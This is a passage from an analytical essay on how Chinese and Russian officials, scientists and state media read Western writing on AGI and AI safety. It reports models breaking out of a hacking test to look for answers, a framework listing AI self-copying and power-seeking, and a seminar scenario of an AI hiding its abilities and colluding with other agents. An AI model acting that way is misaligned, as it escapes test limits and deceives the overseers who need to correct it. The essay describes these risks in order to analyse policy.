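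The British mathematician I. J. Good had described an intelligence explosion in 1965, so the idea was not new. The paper mattered because Gao sat on several bodies that advise the government. But he had briefed the Politburo in 2018, three years before the paper, so the briefing isn't evidence that China's leaders heard this argument from him.

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, more people raised concerns. Huang, then dean of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed laboratory, was one of several senior figures who spoke publicly about the risks in the first half of 2023. That June his academy held a full day of talks on the subject with Western scientists. The most respected voice was Andrew Yao, a dean at Tsinghua University who had worked in the United States for thirty years and won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. In October 2023 Yao and Xue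 Lan co-wrote a paper with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. They warned that unchecked progress could end in human extinction and asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

These scientists don't all fear the same thing. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, one of the founders of AI research in China, thinks that current programs which learn only from data are brittle and easy to fool. Since 2020 he has argued for a "third generation" of AI that also uses explicit knowledge, so that people can understand and trust its results. His argument doesn't depend on anyone ever building a superintelligence. Zhou Bowen, who directs the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Laboratory, is more worried about the speed of progress. He says that safety should improve in step with capability, along a 45-degree line on a graph of the two, but is now well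 behind. At the World AI Conference in July 2024, Zhou and Yao both called for an urgent shift of research towards safety, while Gao described AGI as a distant possibility.

There is good reason to believe these people are sincere. Gao's paper and Yao's first remarks on the subject date from around 2020, before ChatGPT and before Xi had endorsed the principle of human control over AI, so they were hardly repeating an official line. Their warnings later brought them invitations abroad and a national body to run, but nobody could have counted on that in 2020.

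State media have given some of them a platform. In February 2026 a *People's Daily* commentator interviewed Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, about an open letter calling for a temporary ban on developing superintelligence. China Daily printed excerpts in *Superintelligence development* (2026) under the heading "Better slow than sorry", and noted that the views were not necessarily its own.

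### The safety association

The scientists' main institutional success is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of an international AI summit in Paris. Its leaders present it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had set up. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络 ("China AI Development and Safety Research Network"), puts development before safety, the reverse of the order in English.

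Singer and colleagues trace the origins of China's AI safety network to a few well-connected people who saw an opportunity. China's attendance at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, had made AI safety a respectable subject for Chinese policy. Other governments then founded AI safety institutes, and China had no equivalent to send to their meetings. In August 2024 Sheehan reported rumours that Chinese experts were lobbying for one, but also that several parts of the state were competing to run AI policy. Creating a network meant the government didn't have to choose between them.

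The association's best-known figures are Yao; Xue Lan, who advises the State Council (China's cabinet); and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. It shares an address and telephone number with Tsinghua. Its members include the Beijing and Shanghai laboratories and two research bodies under the industry ministry. One of those two bodies, the China Center for Information Industry Development, had done little on AI safety before and may be there to represent industry.

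As of mid-2025 the association mostly represented China abroad. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not test AI models itself, though some of its members did. Singer and colleagues write that these members' tests ranged from checking whether a model would tell someone how to make dangerous chemicals to checking whether it produced content that China considers harmful to its image. The Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, covers both kinds of test.

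The founders appear to be truly worried about catastrophe, but the government probably backed them mainly because it wanted a voice in international talks. Both motives fit the result. A government that wants a voice in those talks needs respected scientists to represent it, but it doesn't need an inspector who can delay its own companies' products.

### From an ethics committee to the emergency plan

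The call to keep AI under human control can be traced from the scholars to the leadership. In September 2021, a science ministry expert committee chaired by Xue Lan published ethical norms that asked developers to make sure AI is always under human control. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 used almost the same words. He repeated the idea at the World AI Conference in July 2026 and also asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, in a passage translated in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*.

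Sheehan describes this kind of path as a funnel, and here one can trace the wording itself. But the phrase "human control" is older than *Situational Awareness* and all the later essays, so they can't be its source. It is also ambiguous, since it could mean that people are able to switch a machine off or that the right people are in charge of it. Sheehan notes that Chinese leaders had long called for AI that is "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", and seemed to mean national control over the technology.

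The Party's position became somewhat more concrete in July 2024, when the Third Plenum, a meeting of its top leaders that sets economic and social policy for years ahead, called for a system to oversee AI safety. The call appears in a passage on public safety, after food and drugs, disaster relief and the prevention of biological hazards, and the plenum dealt with AI-generated content elsewhere. Sheehan therefore thinks the drafters were concerned about large accidents rather than censorship, although they didn't specify which accidents.

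The national emergency plan of February 2025 also lists AI safety alongside hazards such as epidemics and cyberattacks. Officials use the plan to decide what they must prepare for, so being listed there matters more than being mentioned in a speech. But the plan mentions AI safety only briefly and does not describe what an AI emergency would look like.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, is much more explicit about loss of control. Most of it covers familiar problems such as bias, leaked data and illegal content, but it also lists ways AI could become uncontrollable in future. A system might acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. The list could come from a Western paper on loss of control, except for self-awareness, which many Western safety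 researchers consider irrelevant. A second version in 2025 made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. The framework isn't a law, so companies treat it as guidance.

### The security minister's six risks

On 13 September 2026, a day after Amodei asked for a slowdown, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI's dangers in the journal of China's internet regulator. Nothing suggests that he timed it as a reply, according to InternetUA's *Голова китайської розвідки попереджає про ризики, пов'язані зі штучним інтелектом* (2026), a Ukrainian account that draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

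The first of six risks Chen listed was that AI was "directly threatening our political security, institutional security, and ideological security" (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Chen had in mind "hostile forces" who use AI to invent political rumours and stir up anger, cheaply and in bulk. *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) explains that this alarms the ministry because AI can now write huge numbers of varied posts that appear to come from real people, so a campaign against the Party no longer needs many people to run it.

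Chen also warned that foreign intelligence services could use AI to gather state and commercial secrets. He cited two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in the ability to find and exploit software weaknesses, but he did not accuse anyone of using them against China.

In all these cases the danger comes from people. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column, argues that the main difference between the two countries is that Silicon Valley fears rogue machines while Beijing fears that AI will help humans tear society apart. Le Grand Continent's *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026) likewise concludes that the Party worries most about losing political control. That is a fair reading of Chen's essay, but it describes Beijing as a whole less well, because an intelligence chief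 would naturally write about spies and subversion.

According to InternetUA, Chen warned that "certain nations" may cite national security to justify technology controls, monopolise industry standards and build closed systems. Xi had made a similar complaint in July about governments that stretch the concept of national security. Chen's charge is narrower than the reading in *Global Times* that warnings about uncontrollable machines are a cover, because he objects only to the arguments from national security. His complaint is also a little odd, since his own essay treats rumours, business data and chatbots as matters of national security.

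Chen proposed a system of risk control to keep AI's development "healthy and orderly", according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), but he did not ask anyone to slow down. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reported the essay and China's rejection of a slowdown together.

### The *Qiushi* article on human survival

Two months later, on 16 November, *Qiushi* published an article that went further, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), signed Qing Yuan (2026).

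In a paragraph about risks that cross borders, Qing Yuan first lists faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on city water and power systems, and weapons that leave commanders too little time to think. Qing Yuan then turns to a "more alarming" risk, writing that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals people did not expect, which might even threaten human survival.

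jacquesthibs reports two ways of reading this. Sheehan calls it the strongest language about a threat to human existence to appear in so authoritative an outlet. Others may take it as the journal's own opinion and see no change of policy in it. The text gives each side something. Qing Yuan credits Xi with four general principles, including stronger awareness of risk and keeping AI safe and controllable, but doesn't attribute the sentence on survival to him. On the other hand, the editors of this journal would not print such a sentence if they thought the leadership would object. So the article is good evidence that Party members may now discuss extinction as a serious possibility, and weak evidence that the leaders expect it.

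The rest of the article supports a cautious reading. Qing Yuan wants AI to remain under human control, with firm red lines and shared tools for detecting risks, but never suggests slowing its development. Because rival countries are unlikely to agree fully for now, the article recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. This is a sensible way to build trust, but it has little to do with machines that develop their own goals. Qing Yuan also attacks "individual countries" for export controls and for forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations, and blames them for the lack of trust that blocks joint risk assessment. Qing Yuan's warning about loss of control resembles the one in Amodei's earlier essay, but that essay also called for chip controls, which Qing Yuan wants stopped.

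### "Explosion" or "burst"

The *Qiushi* article's key term is 智能爆发 (*zhineng baofa*). Some Chinese readers prefer to translate it as "intelligence burst", which would make it a general phrase for a period of rapid progress, not a reference to the theory Good and Gao described.

Qing Yuan's use of *baofa* is some reason to doubt that the word was meant to signal agreement with the Western theory of an intelligence explosion. *Baofa* describes volcanic eruptions and epidemic outbreaks, and Chinese writers also use it for a boom in sales. The usual Chinese term for the theory is 智能爆炸 (*zhineng baozha*), which uses the word for a bomb exploding. 余华莘's *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究*, a column published on the Sina website in August 2026, uses that term when explaining *Situational Awareness* to Chinese readers.

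The context still favours "explosion". Earlier in the article, Qing Yuan writes that advanced AI agents already show signs of continuous self-evolution, and that traditional methods can't predict the limits of their abilities. Whichever noun Qing Yuan chose, the article's account of an AI that improves itself, becomes unpredictable and ends up with unexpected goals matches the Western theory in outline. The warning about human survival is explicit either way. The choice of noun matters more for showing that a particular Western text influenced the article, because the noun is evidence of that only if it was borrowed.

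### Western ideas and domestic worries

The Western origin of the idea is easiest to see on *Qiushi*'s website, where Zhong Yan (2026) discussed the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI goes out of control?"). The incident, which Amodei later cited, began when two of OpenAI's models broke out of a test of their hacking skills, apparently to look for the answers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Zhong Yan compared them to a candidate who climbs out of the examination hall to search the teacher's desk.

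To explain what had gone wrong, Zhong used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that turns the planet into paperclips because nobody gave it any other goal. The AI could do this without malice, given only a goal and enough tools. Zhong then cited Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance of complete loss of control, a warning from Elon Musk and, for a sceptical view, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. All four work in the West, though Yao, Zhou and Zeng could have made the same points in Chinese.

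Zhong accepts that loss of control is a real risk but blames this case on America's preference for markets over safety. Zhong thinks Europe makes the opposite mistake of regulating too much.

*Global Times* also passed on Western fears. On 10 September 2026 it relayed a warning by three Anthropic researchers that AI could destroy humanity within the decade (translated by Cowhig). Three days later it attacked an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, though evidently not because it objected to such warnings.

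Western writing has thus clearly influenced Chinese ideas about loss of control, but the influence of the race essays in particular is unproven. Gao was writing about an intelligence explosion three years before Aschenbrenner. Chinese writers have also been reacting to events. Zhong wrote about a real break-in, and the models Chen named were real products. Even if nobody in the West had written about superintelligence, a Chinese intelligence chief would still have noticed an American program that finds large numbers of security holes.

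Chinese officials apply the idea of AI safety according to domestic priorities. China's first rules on algorithms, in 2021 and 2022, required "safety/security evaluations" to stop the spread of politically sensitive material and protect citizens' economic and social rights. The China Media Project, a research group that studies the Party's language, warns against equating this idea of safety with the Western one.

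Xi's speech in July 2026 shows how easily the two are confused. He compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. Two days later, the *Qiushi* website explained the comparison in *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026). It listed the risks as biased algorithms, narrow news feeds, misuse of data and wider inequality, but not runaway AI, although Xi had spoken of keeping AI under human control. Zhong's article, published five days after that, was almost entirely about runaway AI.

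Not everyone who writes for the Party's theory journals shares the fear. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, a June article in *Hongqi Wengao*, Yang Jianlei (2026) dismisses panic about machines replacing humans as a misconception that could lead to strategic errors. Yang calls AI a tool with no consciousness, will or moral responsibility. This doesn't quite contradict the November article, because the paperclip story also works if AI is an unconscious tool. But the two articles would give a Party member very different ideas about how worried to be.

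### Cheap talk by the side that is behind?

Chinese critics suspect that Western safety arguments are a way to hold China back. Some people in the West suspect that China talks about safety because it is behind. A country that is behind gains if the leader slows down, and it can warn about the dangers of AI without giving anything up.

The suspicion that Beijing is using safety to slow the Americans down doesn't, in its simplest form, fit what happened in September 2026. The heads of the leading American companies had just agreed that they should slow down, and Amodei's proposal was Beijing's best chance yet to get that result. Beijing could have applauded, or at least kept quiet. Instead, *Global Times* attacked his essay, the foreign ministry complained of "fear-mongering", and neither Chen nor Qing Yuan asked for a slower pace. Beijing may well have feared the chip controls in the plan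 more than it wanted the slowdown, but in that case slowing America down was not its first aim.

A weaker version of the suspicion is more plausible. Talking about safety helps China get a seat in negotiations, appear responsible to developing countries and argue that export controls obstruct cooperation. Sheehan raised this possibility about the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on AI risk that China signed at the 2023 summit. Chinese officials had often said they feared exclusion from international rule-making, and the declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories, so he thought the signature didn't show whether they shared its concerns.

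What a government gives up to prevent a danger helps show whether its concern is sincere. A government that doesn't believe in the danger can still make speeches about it, but is unlikely to give up much to prevent it.

| Statement or act | Cost | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches by Xi, Chen's essay, the *Qiushi* article | Almost none | Officials may discuss the danger openly |
| Signing the Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | None | China wants a part in making the rules |
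| Founding the safety association, 2025 | Small | The state values having experts who can speak on the subject |
| Safety research at universities and the Shanghai AI Laboratory | Scientists' time and scarce computing power | The scientists mean what they say |
| Zhipu's safety commitments at the Seoul summit, 2024 | Some, if the company keeps them | At least one leading company wants to look careful |
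| Licensing chatbots before their release | Months of delay for companies | The Party will pay to control what AI tells the public |
| Limits on foreign access to the best models, under discussion in 2026 | Lost customers and a weaker claim to openness | Nothing yet |

Chatbot licensing is the most telling item because it shows that the Chinese state can slow its AI companies down, and has done so when the danger was political. Baidu had to wait for its licence while Chinese companies were anxious about falling behind ChatGPT. When Singer and colleagues studied the association in 2025, they found no comparable rule requiring developers to test their most advanced models for catastrophic risks.

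Limits on foreign access to Chinese models would be expensive, but even if Beijing adopted them, they would be little evidence that it worried about losing control of AI. They might keep foreigners from misusing a model or learning how it works, but they would not stop it from escaping control inside China. A government worried about that would test models before its own companies used them, or limit how far models may train themselves. Zhipu and Tencent were publicly working on self-improvement through the autumn of 2026, which suggests that officials had not stopped such work.

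The lack of action that requires real sacrifice doesn't prove that the concern is insincere, however. Chinese policy advisers often repeat an old Party saying, which Sheehan translates as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," where "security" is again *anquan*. To someone who believes this, underdeveloped AI is itself a danger to the country, and may well seem a more immediate one than losing control of AI. They could sincerely fear losing control and still oppose every measure that slows AI down. Amodei reasons in much the same way when he says that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead allows. By that reasoning, China has no room to slow down because it has no lead.

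## How do Russian experts and state media read the same writing?

Russian experts have published little about the Western essays on AGI. The few who discuss advanced AI mostly write about national power and ask how Russia can avoid depending on other countries' systems. Some also warn that people could lose control of AI, using Western ideas to explain the danger. The accusation that American safety arguments are cover for containment has appeared mainly in articles that Russian state media took from China.

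The evidence for Russia is thin, consisting of a small number of individual texts, and one more article could change these conclusions. For China, Duff collected 61 articles and counted what they left out, but nobody seems to have done the same for Russia. Russian coverage of *AI 2027* is especially hard to find. Russians may have ignored the scenario, but some of the Chinese posts about it had only a few dozen views, and Russian posts with so few views would be easy to miss. Many Russians also discuss the news on Telegram, whose channels search engines cover badly.

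Some of the Russian debate also happens in private. At a seminar in December 2025, a student asked whether Russia had anything like the Western argument between optimists, pessimists and centrists about AI. The speaker, Yulia Tseshkovskaya, said it did, but that the discussion was "more closed in nature", according to PIR Center's *Artificial Intelligence in the Context of International Security* (2025). She said that Russian developers speak in public less often than Western ones and that much of the argument takes place inside the AI Alliance, the body that drew up Russia's plan for regulating AI until 2030. A lack of press coverage is therefore weak evidence of a lack of interest. But the private debate she described was about regulation, so it may also have had little to do with AGI.

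### An engineer reads *Situational Awareness*

The most direct Russian response to one of the essays is an article by Anton Kolonin for the Russian International Affairs Council, apparently written in 2024. Kolonin, an engineer, founded the AI project Aigents and works on SingularityNET, an international network for AI software. He calls Aschenbrenner's title a military term and infers that Aschenbrenner wrote the essay mainly for soldiers and politicians. In Kolonin's summary, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence within three years. He urges American leaders to secure "total U.S. dominance" by restricting what other "centers of power" can develop and making further American work secret.

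That is a fair account of part of the essay, but Aschenbrenner uses "situational awareness" mostly to mean the insight of a few hundred people, many of them in San Francisco, who he thinks can see what is coming. Kolonin doesn't mention that Aschenbrenner wanted the American lead partly to gain time for making AI safe.

AI Era kept the warning in *AI 2027* and left out the rivalry between states, and Kolonin's omission is roughly the reverse. This contrast is not enough to conclude that the two countries differ in the same way, because Kolonin was writing for a foreign-policy council, whose readers want to know about dominance, and AI Era was writing for people who follow technology.

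Kolonin cites a second American work for the same idea, *The Age of AI* by the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and a third author. He reads it as showing that AGI could be a tool of national and military domination. Schmidt later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns that a bid for dominance would provoke sabotage. A Russian reader who associated Schmidt with domination because of Kolonin would have found a different argument there.

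Kolonin spends most of the article doubting that AGI is close. He starts from a definition that several Western AI researchers proposed about twenty years earlier, in which AGI achieves complex goals in complex surroundings, with limited resources, and adapts as those surroundings change. Language models fail this test, he argues, for several reasons:

- They learn once and then stay the same. Training ChatGPT took more than a month on a large cluster, and would take over 300 years on a single card, so a model can't keep learning from a changing world.
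- They use too much energy to meet the condition about limited resources.
- They invent answers when they lack data. Companies such as Palantir, an American maker of military and intelligence software, reduce the problem with "knowledge graphs", which are structured maps of facts, but people still have to build these by hand.

Kolonin goes beyond the definition by also requiring that people be able to inspect what an AI knows if it is to make decisions about health or security. He wants to join neural networks to explicit logic, so that the networks produce intuitive answers and the logic works in steps that a person can check. He proposed such a design in 2022, so he has an interest in showing that language models are not enough.

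Some of Kolonin's doubts are now out of date. He was writing about systems that answered questions and often got the answers wrong. In November 2026, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti, Vladimir Putin described AI agents that plan their own work, use other devices, and find and correct their own mistakes.

Kolonin's policy advice doesn't depend on that forecast. He argues that companies, government agencies and citizens should not risk losing access to the computers they rely on because those are in a foreign cloud and international relations have worsened. AGI should be able to run at least on a company's own server, within its own state's jurisdiction. He suggests that logic-based methods could help because they need less computing power. Like the Chinese and American theories of AGI that Qian found suspiciously convenient, Kolonin's theory suits his own country, because Russia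 is short of chips and would benefit if AGI needed fewer of them.

Kolonin also mentions that a community of Russian-speaking AGI developers held a workshop on Aschenbrenner's essay and published a recording and transcript. So at least some Russian technologists read the essay closely within months, though most of the other Russian texts come from people who study international politics.

Not every Russian writer is as doubtful as Kolonin. Forpost's *Future world and artificial intelligence technologies* (2025), a commentary on a Russian news site, adopts the race framing almost entirely. It cites unnamed experts who expect AGI to surpass people in every field and to have an impact comparable to that of nuclear weapons. It also says that competition over language models is increasingly an "arms race" whose winner could radically shift the world's economic balance.

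### Warnings about losing control

Tseshkovskaya, who sits on PIR Center's advisory board, gave the clearest Russian warning about loss of control at a seminar on 3 December 2025. The centre held it with MGIMO, the foreign ministry's university, and the audience included master's students in international security. She said the move from today's AI to AGI might happen in secret, because a system that realised it had overtaken human intelligence could hide the fact and start to train itself. It would get better with each round, and by the time people noticed, she warned, "intervening may already be impossible".

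This combines recursive self-improvement with deception. Both ideas appear in *AI 2027*, which the PIR Center summary doesn't mention. The rest of her talk also followed Western research. She divided experts into "doomers", centrists and optimists, and explained AI safety in terms of specification (giving a system the right goals), robustness (keeping it reliable under errors and attacks) and assurance (keeping people able to supervise it and step in). She said that nobody had yet worked out how to align AI with human values.

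One student asked whether many AI agents with different jobs could restrain one another, so that no single superintelligence took over. Tseshkovskaya replied with an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. The objection is that people might not notice that one agent had developed a dangerous hidden aim, but the other agents might notice and decide to cooperate.

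Nothing in the summary suggests that Tseshkovskaya suspected these arguments of serving American interests. When another student asked about terrorists using AI to make chemical or biological weapons, she said the main obstacle to preventing it was that big technology companies are reluctant to accept strict rules. Liu Shaoshan, the robotics researcher in Shenzhen, had complained that AI companies gain from sounding dangerous. Her complaint was nearly the opposite, that the companies resist rules their products make necessary.

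She also told the students that states able to build AI fully into government and defence would gain significant strategic advantages. Like Aschenbrenner, she accepted both that AI could escape control and that states would profit from having it. People who work on arms control, as PIR Center's staff do, are used to thinking about weapons that help a state but endanger everyone. But these were one speaker's views at one seminar, and she said Russia was still busy with basic technological problems and expanding its computing capacity.

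### AI ethics as a contest between states

Eight months earlier, *Russia in Global Affairs* had published a more sceptical view. In *Artificial Intelligence Ethics as a Realm of International Discursive Competition*, Pomozova and Litvak (2025) write that AGI goes rogue and subjugates or eliminates humanity "only in the most catastrophic speculations". They then discuss harms that today's systems already cause or make possible, such as biased answers, forged videos, and mistakes by courts and police that rely on software.

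Pomozova and Litvak seem to doubt the story of a machine that conquers humanity, but they accept that people can lose control of machines in less spectacular ways. In the same article, they describe the possibility of AI escaping human control as increasingly frightening, and suggest that it may push states towards common rules. They also warn that as long as nobody can see how these systems reach their decisions, nobody can guarantee that military AI will obey its commanders.

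Russian experts are most interested in who writes the rules. The United States, the European Union, China and Russia all promise safe, transparent AI under human supervision, often in nearly the same words. Pomozova and Litvak argue that the aims behind this language differ, and that countries therefore compete over whose version others will adopt. They expect the leaders in AI to set ethical standards that suit their own interests, without accepting limits on themselves. They think no binding treaty exists because states fear that inspections might benefit a rival.

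This is close to Li Yuhua's fear that any agreement on slowing AI would start from American practice. Pomozova and Litvak draw a more hopeful conclusion for their own country. They admit that Russia's ethical rules came late and were mostly a response to other people's, but think Russia could offer its own standards to countries that share its values and form an "ethical coalition" with them. They criticise American and European documents for insisting on inclusivity and gender balance, and believe that Russian caution about putting ideology into data could become an advantage. Their complaint is mostly about values, while the usual Chinese complaint in September 2026 was about chips and market share.

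The Valdai Club has published a joint Russian and Chinese report on a similar subject, *'Rewiring': Artificial Intelligence and Power in Global Politics*. Anna Sytnik of St Petersburg State University led the team, which includes a Chinese contributor, Nan Hao, a fellow of the Ploughshares Fund, an American foundation that works to reduce nuclear dangers. In the foreword, Timofey Bordachev of the club writes that AI shapes states' power and decisions, and he does not mention AGI or loss of control.

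Bordachev also says that the report, unlike virtually all other publications on the subject, "is not a product of corporate or state propaganda". Taken literally, this dismisses both Amodei's essays and the replies in *Global Times* as propaganda. This suspicion is broader than the cover reading because it doesn't single out American safety arguments, but Bordachev gives no evidence for it. His claim that the report is independent is also bold, given that Putin usually addresses the club's annual meeting.

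Two smaller academic texts also focus on geopolitics rather than runaway machines. The abstract of *Artificial Intelligence as an Element of Global Confrontation of States* (2025), from the Russian journal *Vlast'*, lists sanctions, technological sovereignty, the manipulation of information and meddling by transnational corporations, but not loss of control over AI. In the conference abstract *От Big Data к Big Power*, Дресвянин (2025), a postgraduate at MGIMO, writes of a challenge to human control over history, but the uncontrolled process he describes is AI's redistribution of power among states. He thinks this calls for new international agreements.

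### Russian and Chinese military writing

Military planners in both countries keep their discussions secret, but military academics publish a great deal. Puranen and Kukkola (2025), in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*, analysed Russian and Chinese writing on AI and war from January 2014 to October 2024. They read military journals, books and newspapers in the original languages, grouped what each side wrote about AI by theme, and reduced the themes to core assumptions, seven for Russia and six for China. The Russian and Chinese writers differ mainly in how much change they expect AI to bring.

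| Subject | Russian military writers | Chinese military writers |
|---|---|---|
| Command | AI supports the commander | People and AI decide together as a "hybrid intelligence" |
| Robots | Useful and cheap, but fully autonomous ones are 10 to 15 years away | Robots gradually take over the fighting while people move to the rear |
| Organisation of armies | They rarely discuss it | Traditional units give way to changing networks of people and machines |
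| Information | AI strengthens older methods of psychological and information warfare | AI opens a new struggle over the enemy's thinking |
| Strategic meaning | More a threat than an opportunity | A chance to leap ahead of the United States |

The Russian writers think AI is important. Some estimate that it could make weapons five to fifteen times as effective, and several hope that it will offer an "asymmetric" answer to the West, meaning a cheap way to exploit a richer enemy's weak points. But they fit it into ideas they already had. Puranen and Kukkola conclude that the Russians see AI as an important tool, while the Chinese see it as transforming war.

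Nuclear weapons probably account for some of the Russian anxiety. Russian scholars fear that AI will improve sensors, missile defence and precision weapons so much that an enemy could destroy a country's leadership or its nuclear forces in a first strike. Aschenbrenner similarly wrote that superintelligence could make sensors good enough to find a rival's submarines. The Russian scholars have made their argument independently of him, in articles from 2016 onwards, and without assuming that anyone would build a superintelligence. His argument ought to worry Russia's government more than most, since Russia's claim to be a great power depends so heavily on its nuclear arsenal.

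According to the study, many Chinese military scholars, and possibly the army's leaders, believe that a country which moved first in "intelligentised" warfare could challenge American dominance even if only a small part of its forces had changed. This is closer to the idea of a decisive advantage than civilian texts such as the Five-Year Plan and Xi's speeches come. Yet the scholars' belief in a first-mover advantage evidently doesn't depend on expecting AGI soon, since they think the lead would come from drones, data and faster decisions. Two of them, Hu Zhongqiang and Sun Jianfeng, do foresee AGI commanding whole military formations, but only in an undefined distant future, some time after a phase that they place around the 2050s.

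Russian and Chinese scholars measure themselves against the United States and fear falling further behind it. Puranen and Kukkola therefore expect changes in American thinking about AI to affect thinking in both countries. Their evidence ends four months after Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, so it can't show whether the race essays had that effect. They also warn that debates in Russian military journals don't always match what the armed forces prepare for.

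### Putin and the "ruler of the world"

Putin framed AI as a race before the essayists did. In September 2017, nearly seven years before Aschenbrenner, he expressed the idea of a decisive advantage by saying that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Julien Nocetti, a scholar mentioned by Puranen and Kukkola, thinks Putin was responding to China's new plan for AI. If so, the remark came from competition between governments rather than from the ideas of writers in San Francisco.

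Russian outlets disagree about whether he still believes that leaders in AI will become masters of the world. On 26 November 2026 he spoke at AI Journey, a yearly conference in Moscow run by Sber, Russia's largest bank. The business news service RBC reported that he had revised his old remark, saying that even the newest models don't guarantee superiority and that people and autonomous systems have to work together. Infox, another news site, reported that he had repeated the warning in the same speech and reminded the audience that he had said so ten years earlier. Both accounts could be accurate if he recalled the old line and then qualified it.

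The revision would be convenient for Putin. Russia doesn't have the newest models, so he has good reason to say that they aren't enough. It would also put him at odds with Trump, who still holds the older view.

On safety, Putin said that with more autonomy and the arrival of AI agents, AI could become an even more powerful tool in human hands, for creation or for harm, including military harm. RIA Novosti's headline made this more alarming by replacing the word for "tool" (*orudie*) with the word for "weapon" (*oruzhie*), which differs by one letter in Russian. Neither version describes a machine that acts against its owner's wishes. Putin noticed the same growth in autonomy that worries Amodei, but he saw the danger in what people would do with more capable AI.

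He also warned about dependence. Lenta.ru quoted him as saying that Russia must not end up in a situation where "they press a button on us and everything stops working". He said Russia would therefore keep developing its own foundation models, the large general models on which companies build their products. According to Infox, he argued that AI has to be sovereign because a model can carry the foreign values its makers trained it on.

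The Russian word *bezopasnost* (безопасность) covers both "safety" and "security", as *anquan* does in Chinese, and is as hard to translate. The state broadcaster RT reported Putin as saying that Russia itself must control the *bezopasnost*, quality and behaviour of its own models. In this speech he was probably talking more about preventing foreign control than about alignment, though an American engineer might read "control the safety and behaviour of models" as a reference to alignment. According to a headline in the business newspaper Vedomosti, he called for protecting critical infrastructure from "incidents" with AI, which might mean accidents, attacks or both.

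Most of these themes predate the speech. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Putin to Boost AI Work in Russia to Fight 'Dangerous' Western Monopoly* reported that in November 2023 Putin promised more money for supercomputers and language model research to counter that monopoly, and that he said nobody could ban AI. The Peninsula's *AI-based solutions are crucial to state, technological, and value sovereignty of country* (2025), a sponsored article in a Qatari newspaper, summarised his speech at that year's AI Journey for foreign readers. In April 2026 he told a Kremlin meeting that Russian developers should create and train foundation models without relying on foreign libraries of algorithms, and tied the work to national defence, according to www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026). Business Magazine's *Russia to Unite State and Business Efforts for AI Development*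 (2026) presented the same meeting in terms of competitiveness and technological independence.

In November 2026 he again said that Russia should support AI instead of trying to stop progress with bans, and called for developing it in Russia's interests. Life.ru, a news site that receives money from Russia's digital ministry, illustrated its report on his remarks with an image its editors had made with ChatGPT.

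He had said much the same in 2023 about a proposed moratorium on new models, so he was not necessarily answering Amodei's September request for a slowdown, despite the timing. According to Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026), he also promised to spread AI through the whole economy and daily life. Izvestia reported that he proposed extending Russia's AI strategy to 2036. Like China's AI+ plan, this programme is about adopting AI, and nothing in these accounts suggests a crash effort to build AGI.

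Russia's law on large foundation models plainly regulates products that already existed, though a foreign reader could easily mistake its definition of these models for a definition of AGI. Putin signed the law in July 2026, and it defines the models as programs that perform many intellectual tasks "on the same level as a human", according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). The law also sets a minimum size of a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a model can pass that threshold and still run on a good phone.

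On the day of Putin's speech, RBC also reported in a headline that Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church, saw the approach of the apocalypse in the development of AI. At least one very prominent Russian therefore fears AI as the end of the world, though he presumably draws more on the Book of Revelation than on Yudkowsky's writing.

### Two articles borrowed from *Global Times*

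The only Russian state-media reactions to Amodei's September essay that are easy to find came from a Chinese newspaper, the *Global Times*. Sputnik ran one item on 17 September and a second *Global Times* article in full a week later, crediting the newspaper in the closing line.

The second article never mentions Russia. Its three experts and government spokesperson are all Chinese, and its evidence is about the contest between China and the United States, including a Stanford estimate that the best American models were only 2.7% ahead in overall performance. Sputnik didn't point out that Western governments restrict sales of advanced chips to Russia too.

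Republishing the article shows that the editors found it useful to present Amodei's argument to a foreign audience as a cover for American interests. Many of those readers already distrust Washington, and the article accuses the United States of protecting its "technological hegemony". Republishing it also took the editors almost no work. Their choice doesn't show that Russian specialists had considered Amodei's argument and reached the same conclusion.

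Putin was already complaining about a Western monopoly in AI almost three years earlier, so Russia didn't need to borrow from China the idea that American companies want to dominate. The Sputnik articles took a narrower claim from *Global Times*, that a call for safety is a means of containment. Counting them as a separate Russian opinion alongside the Chinese articles would therefore count the same opinion twice.

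### Reading about the race from far behind

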